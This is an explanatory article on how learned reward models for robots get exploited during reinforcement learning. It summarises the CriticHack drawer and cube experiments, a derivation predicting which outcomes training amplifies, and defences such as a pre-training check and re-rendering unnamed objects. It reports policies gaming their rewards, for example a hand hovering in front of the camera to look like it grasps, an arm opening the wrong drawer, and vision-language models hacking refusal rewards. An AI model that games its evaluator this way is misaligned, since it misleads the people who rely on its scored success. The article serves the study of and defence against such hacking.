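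A team that adopts such a model still needs to measure how often it is wrong on the team's own task. As with a written check, ruling out a false-positive rate of 1% takes about 300 confirmed failures, all of which the model must reject. Fang and colleagues' arm made 76 attempts an hour, so collecting that many failures at the same rate would take about four hours even if every attempt failed. Fitting a distance sensor is probably less work if the task involves a drawer. No such sensor can detect whether a table is tidy, and people may first have to agree on which of the 300 tables are untidy.

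## How agents exploit learned reward models

A learned reward model can pick up errors from the people who train it. In 2017 work on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the ball. The raters preferred these clips, so training reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed this problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

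Vision-language models make similar mistakes when they replace human raters. In an experiment from *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a model watched a simulated robot practise assembling a nut and judged whether it had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel. When Schroeder and colleagues left most imperfect attempts out of SOLE-R1's training, policies could earn high scores by moving the gripper near a handle or, much as in the 2017 case, by blocking the camera's view of a failure.

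Measuring the real success rate exposes these cases because the rate stays low. Exploitation is harder to notice when a policy gets better at its task but also fails more often in a particular way.

### More right drawers and more wrong ones

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a drawer task. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The starting policy, a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, made 512 test attempts, of which 17.2% succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

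The researchers then trained this policy with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. Robometer used eight video frames to estimate the probability that the task was complete at the end of the attempt, and this estimate was the reward. In control runs, the reward came from the simulator and was the distance the middle drawer was open divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. With the simulator's measurement, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Since the task, policy and algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. All five Robometer runs showed the increase, as did three repeat runs. RoboReward did no better:

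| Reward during training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on a real arm | Wrong drawer on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The researchers tested the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. Robometer training nearly tripled the rate of wrong-object failures. The gap between Robometer and the simulator's measurement was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. There were too few trials to show which reward led to more successes.

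Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of the additional successes were flawed because the arm also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm. With the simulator's measurement, about a quarter of the additional successes had this flaw.

### Why an accurate judge missed the problem

Before training, Robometer appeared to distinguish this policy's successes from its failures well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

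But most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failed attempts, 352 opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer separated successes from these with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-object failures, the figure was only 0.539. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

$$\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914+\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539\approx 0.850.$$

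Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also used Robometer to score the same videos under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). The scores reflected the type of action but not which drawer the instruction specified.

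Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues showed that Robometer matches videos to instructions better than its competitors do. Its training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the video and instruction usually come from different tasks. A model can therefore learn to distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup without learning to tell one drawer from another.

The error also affects when attempts end. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had criticised RoboReward for ending attempts too early when the robot handled the wrong object. In Robometer's own training recipe, an attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that, in a related set of drawer attempts, this threshold would have stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Training with the full recipe again raised wrong-object failures by about 11 points.

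### Which outcomes training makes more common

A short derivation explains how both outcomes can grow together. Let $p_0(c)$ be the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome $c$, and let $r_c$ be the score for that outcome. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy. If all attempts with the same outcome get the same score, training looks for new shares $p(c)$ that maximise

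$$\sum_c p(c)\,r_c-\beta\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain. This means that $r_c-\beta\ln\big(p(c)/p_0(c)\big)$ is the same for every outcome, so

$$p(c)=\frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its own $e^{r_c/\beta}$ is above this average. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, so an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt, even if it scores below success.

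On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Starting share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
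| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

Robometer ranks the outcomes correctly on average, but wrong-object failures become more common because most of the attempts they replace score much lower. A verifier that gave 1 for success and 0 for any failure would raise the success rate to 61% and reduce wrong-object failures to 7%.

A heavier penalty only slows the change. With $\beta=2$, successes rise to 20% and wrong-object failures rise to 16%. Wrong-object failures also kept increasing in Luo and colleagues' experiments as the policy moved further from its starting point.

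A better starting policy would be less vulnerable. If 90% of attempts succeeded and the two kinds of failure made up 5% each, the average score would be 0.616, slightly above the 0.61 for a wrong-object failure. A strong penalty would then make wrong-object failures slightly rarer. But this protection depends on successes scoring higher than wrong-object failures, which was not the case for a second starting policy that Luo and colleagues tested on a different drawer layout. There, wrong-object failures averaged 0.70 and successes 0.63.

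The table gives every attempt with the same outcome the same score, but real scores vary. Luo and colleagues therefore applied the formula to each attempt separately and chose $\beta$ to match the increase in reward during training. The formula then predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For some other rewards, the formula greatly overestimated the gain in success. It only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also create new behaviour, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

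If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, strong optimization can also reduce success. In another set of drawer experiments, the policy network stayed fixed and GRPO only chose among 24 sequences of starting noise. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed this drop.

### Predicting the effect on another task

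Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a task where an arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. Half of the starting policy's 48 demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, so the policy often chose the wrong cube.

This policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so training it to favour one position would make it choose the other less often. Because stacking the decoy therefore competes directly with stacking the target, the researchers compared the scores of these two outcomes instead of using the average of all attempts. Robometer generally gave higher scores when the arm stacked the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

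When the target was in the first position and a nearly red decoy was in the second, the learned reward model's scores averaged 0.67 for decoy stacks and 0.55 for target stacks. As the researchers predicted, decoy stacks became more common with training on this reward, rising from 20% to 69%. Training on the simulator's success signal instead eliminated them.

The researchers then swapped the cubes and predicted that decoy stacks would not increase. They fell from 18% to zero. The same happened in a third arrangement, in which the target was in the first position but the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more easily, which was enough to make the target's position the better choice on average. Success reached at least 84% in both arrangements.

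Robometer could therefore look excellent or badly flawed on this task, depending on where the researchers put the cubes. The predictions are good evidence for the rule because the researchers made them before training.

### Checking a reward before training

The same rule provides a simple test to run before training. A team runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores videos of the attempts with the reward model. Training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if they score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with.

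Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine combinations of starting policy, task and reward. It correctly predicted an increase in five and no increase in the other four. They made seven of these predictions before training. The check also works on videos of a real robot arm. In physical trials of the starting policy, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

A program can label attempts in simulation, but a person has to watch them on a physical robot. If each attempt took 30 seconds to label, labelling 512 would take a little over four hours, compared with 42 hours for all 5,040 attempts in a training run. Someone also has to know which failure to look for. If the labels distinguish only success from failure, the wrong-drawer attempts are grouped with many low-scoring failures and are hard to notice, as they were in the overall AUROC.

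### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, the team needs to change the reward. Luo and colleagues designed a repair that removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the saved state for each of the eight video frames. It returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut.

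On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed almost the same, at 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.27, so the check predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measurement. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training.

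The repaired reward eliminated decoy stacks in the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong and raised success from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer farther than that, and training with the rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512. A looser limit, such as the 1 cm in the earlier hypothetical drawer check, might work better.

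The repair needs the simulator's full state and a list of the objects named in the instruction, but no success labels. A team with both can often write an ordinary success check, so the repair is more useful when success is hard to define. For example, a simulator could put back everything except a cloth, and the reward model could then score whether the robot had folded it.

The program could also hide damage. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer evaluates the scene. Training would still need a separate penalty for disturbing other objects.

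CriticHack covers only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its physical trials cover only the drawer task. Both tasks make mistakes easy, since one drawer starts partly open and half of the stacking demonstrations use the decoy. The policies were small, specialized models, not general-purpose VLAs. The experiments show that a rising success rate can hide a growing failure, but not how often this happens in ordinary robot training.

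### Hidden harm in other experiments

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer or refuse questions about images. A stronger model compared each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning. When the reward included a keyword match with a reference answer, the largest model's responses improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, but 26.4% of individual responses got worse. When the reward depended only on the form of the response, 54.9% got worse.

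In several settings, reward hacking was more common among responses whose reward had increased than among all responses. This suggests that training was reinforcing bad responses, not just failing to correct them. The evidence is indirect for robotics, since these models produced text and another AI model judged the results.

Robot reward models also miss failures that don't involve the wrong object. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of these models with people's judgments of real robot attempts. When judging which of two attempts at simple picking and placing was better, the models matched people's choices in 72% to 77% of cases. For tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the team's own recordings, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three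 models kept raising their scores as the lid moved towards the table.

A reward model can judge recorded attempts well and still be unsafe to train on. In their benchmark, Liang, Lin and colleagues found that three of the models scored at least half of the convincing-looking failures as high as a typical success or higher. Robometer was among the best, with only a few failures scoring that high, but policies trained on its scores still learned to open the wrong drawer.

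### Other defences

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on hard negative examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. A team can create these from existing recordings. For example, if it has 50 videos of successful openings for each of three drawers, pairing every video with the instructions for the other two drawers gives 300 hard negatives. Reversing or shortening successful videos also creates negatives without new recordings, but neither method teaches a model to distinguish one drawer from another.

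Real failures include mistakes that nobody thought to invent. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues added 1,929 failed attempts to the training data for a version of Robometer in an experiment on LIBERO. The model's ranking score $\tau$ on unseen tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.92, and policies learned faster from the improved model.

A general model can also use failures as examples in its prompt. When Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 descriptions and videos of failures at the task it was judging, its scores agreed better with people's preferences and included fewer serious false positives. This requires no retraining, but someone has to collect failures for each task. The team did not train policies on the new scores, so policies could still find new ways to exploit them.

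A stricter reward model may give the agent too little guidance. When SOLE-R1 could not clearly detect whether the robot had grasped or inserted an object, its cautious scores reduced reward hacking but also gave less credit for useful intermediate steps.

Combining several reward models in an ensemble helps only if they make different mistakes. Yao and colleagues cite research on image generation in which ensembles only partly reduced hacking. The CriticHack results suggest why. For the same starting policy, both Robometer and RoboReward scored wrong-object failures well above the average attempt:

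| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

If several reward models make the same mistake, averaging their scores does not correct it. Lowering the reward when the models disagree would not help much either, because they agree on the mistake.

The choice of algorithm can affect how quickly a policy finds an exploit. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward that gave credit only for one exact refusal phrase. After training with GRPO, 48% to 53% of responses showed reward hacking, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO. GRPO learned the exploit more slowly, but that doesn't solve the problem if training continues long enough.

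A small classifier for one task can work better than a general reward model. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 simulated drawer attempts, each labelled as a success or failure. Some came from policies that had already practised against learned rewards, so the data probably included the kinds of mistakes those rewards encourage. Starting from the policy with the second drawer layout, they compared three rewards:

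| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked no better than using the classifier alone. In simulation, the labels came from the simulator's state. On a physical robot, a person could label 384 attempts in a little over three hours, at 30 seconds each. For a task such as folding cloth, labeling by hand might be the reliable option that takes the least work.
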